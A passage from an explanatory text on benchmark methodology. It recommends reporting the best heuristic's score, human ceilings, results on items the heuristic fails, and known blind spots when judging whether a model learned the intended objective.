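Sometimes no affordable task meets every criterion. The team can still run the experiment if it reports which criteria the task failed and narrows its claim accordingly.

The most useful addition to a report of a model's score is the best heuristic's score. If a model scores 85 percent on Task A, the report should also give the heuristic's 78 and the ceiling of 92. These scores would show that the model did better than the known heuristic, though it may have learned a more refined version of the same rule. Zhu and colleagues' checklist also includes reporting the scores of trivial agents and estimating how much any unavoidable flaw affects the results. Eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

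The team should also report separate results for the items that the heuristic gets wrong, which would number about 220 in a 1,000-item version of Task A. A model that follows only the heuristic gets none of these right, so success on them is much better evidence than the overall score. Some of them will be mislabeled or unusually hard, so the team also needs to measure the human ceiling on them. If the team can remove the shortcut from some items without changing anything else, it can run both versions and report the difference, which Shao and colleagues call the "Mislead gap".

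Readers also need to know which heuristics nobody tested. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34 percent specified the risks they covered. They recommend that benchmarks list their known blind spots. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item.

If the headroom is close to zero, a high score is not evidence that the model learned the objective and shouldn't be reported as such. A low score can still be informative, because a model that scores well below the ceiling has failed to learn the objective fully or to apply it reliably, even if the task contains shortcuts.
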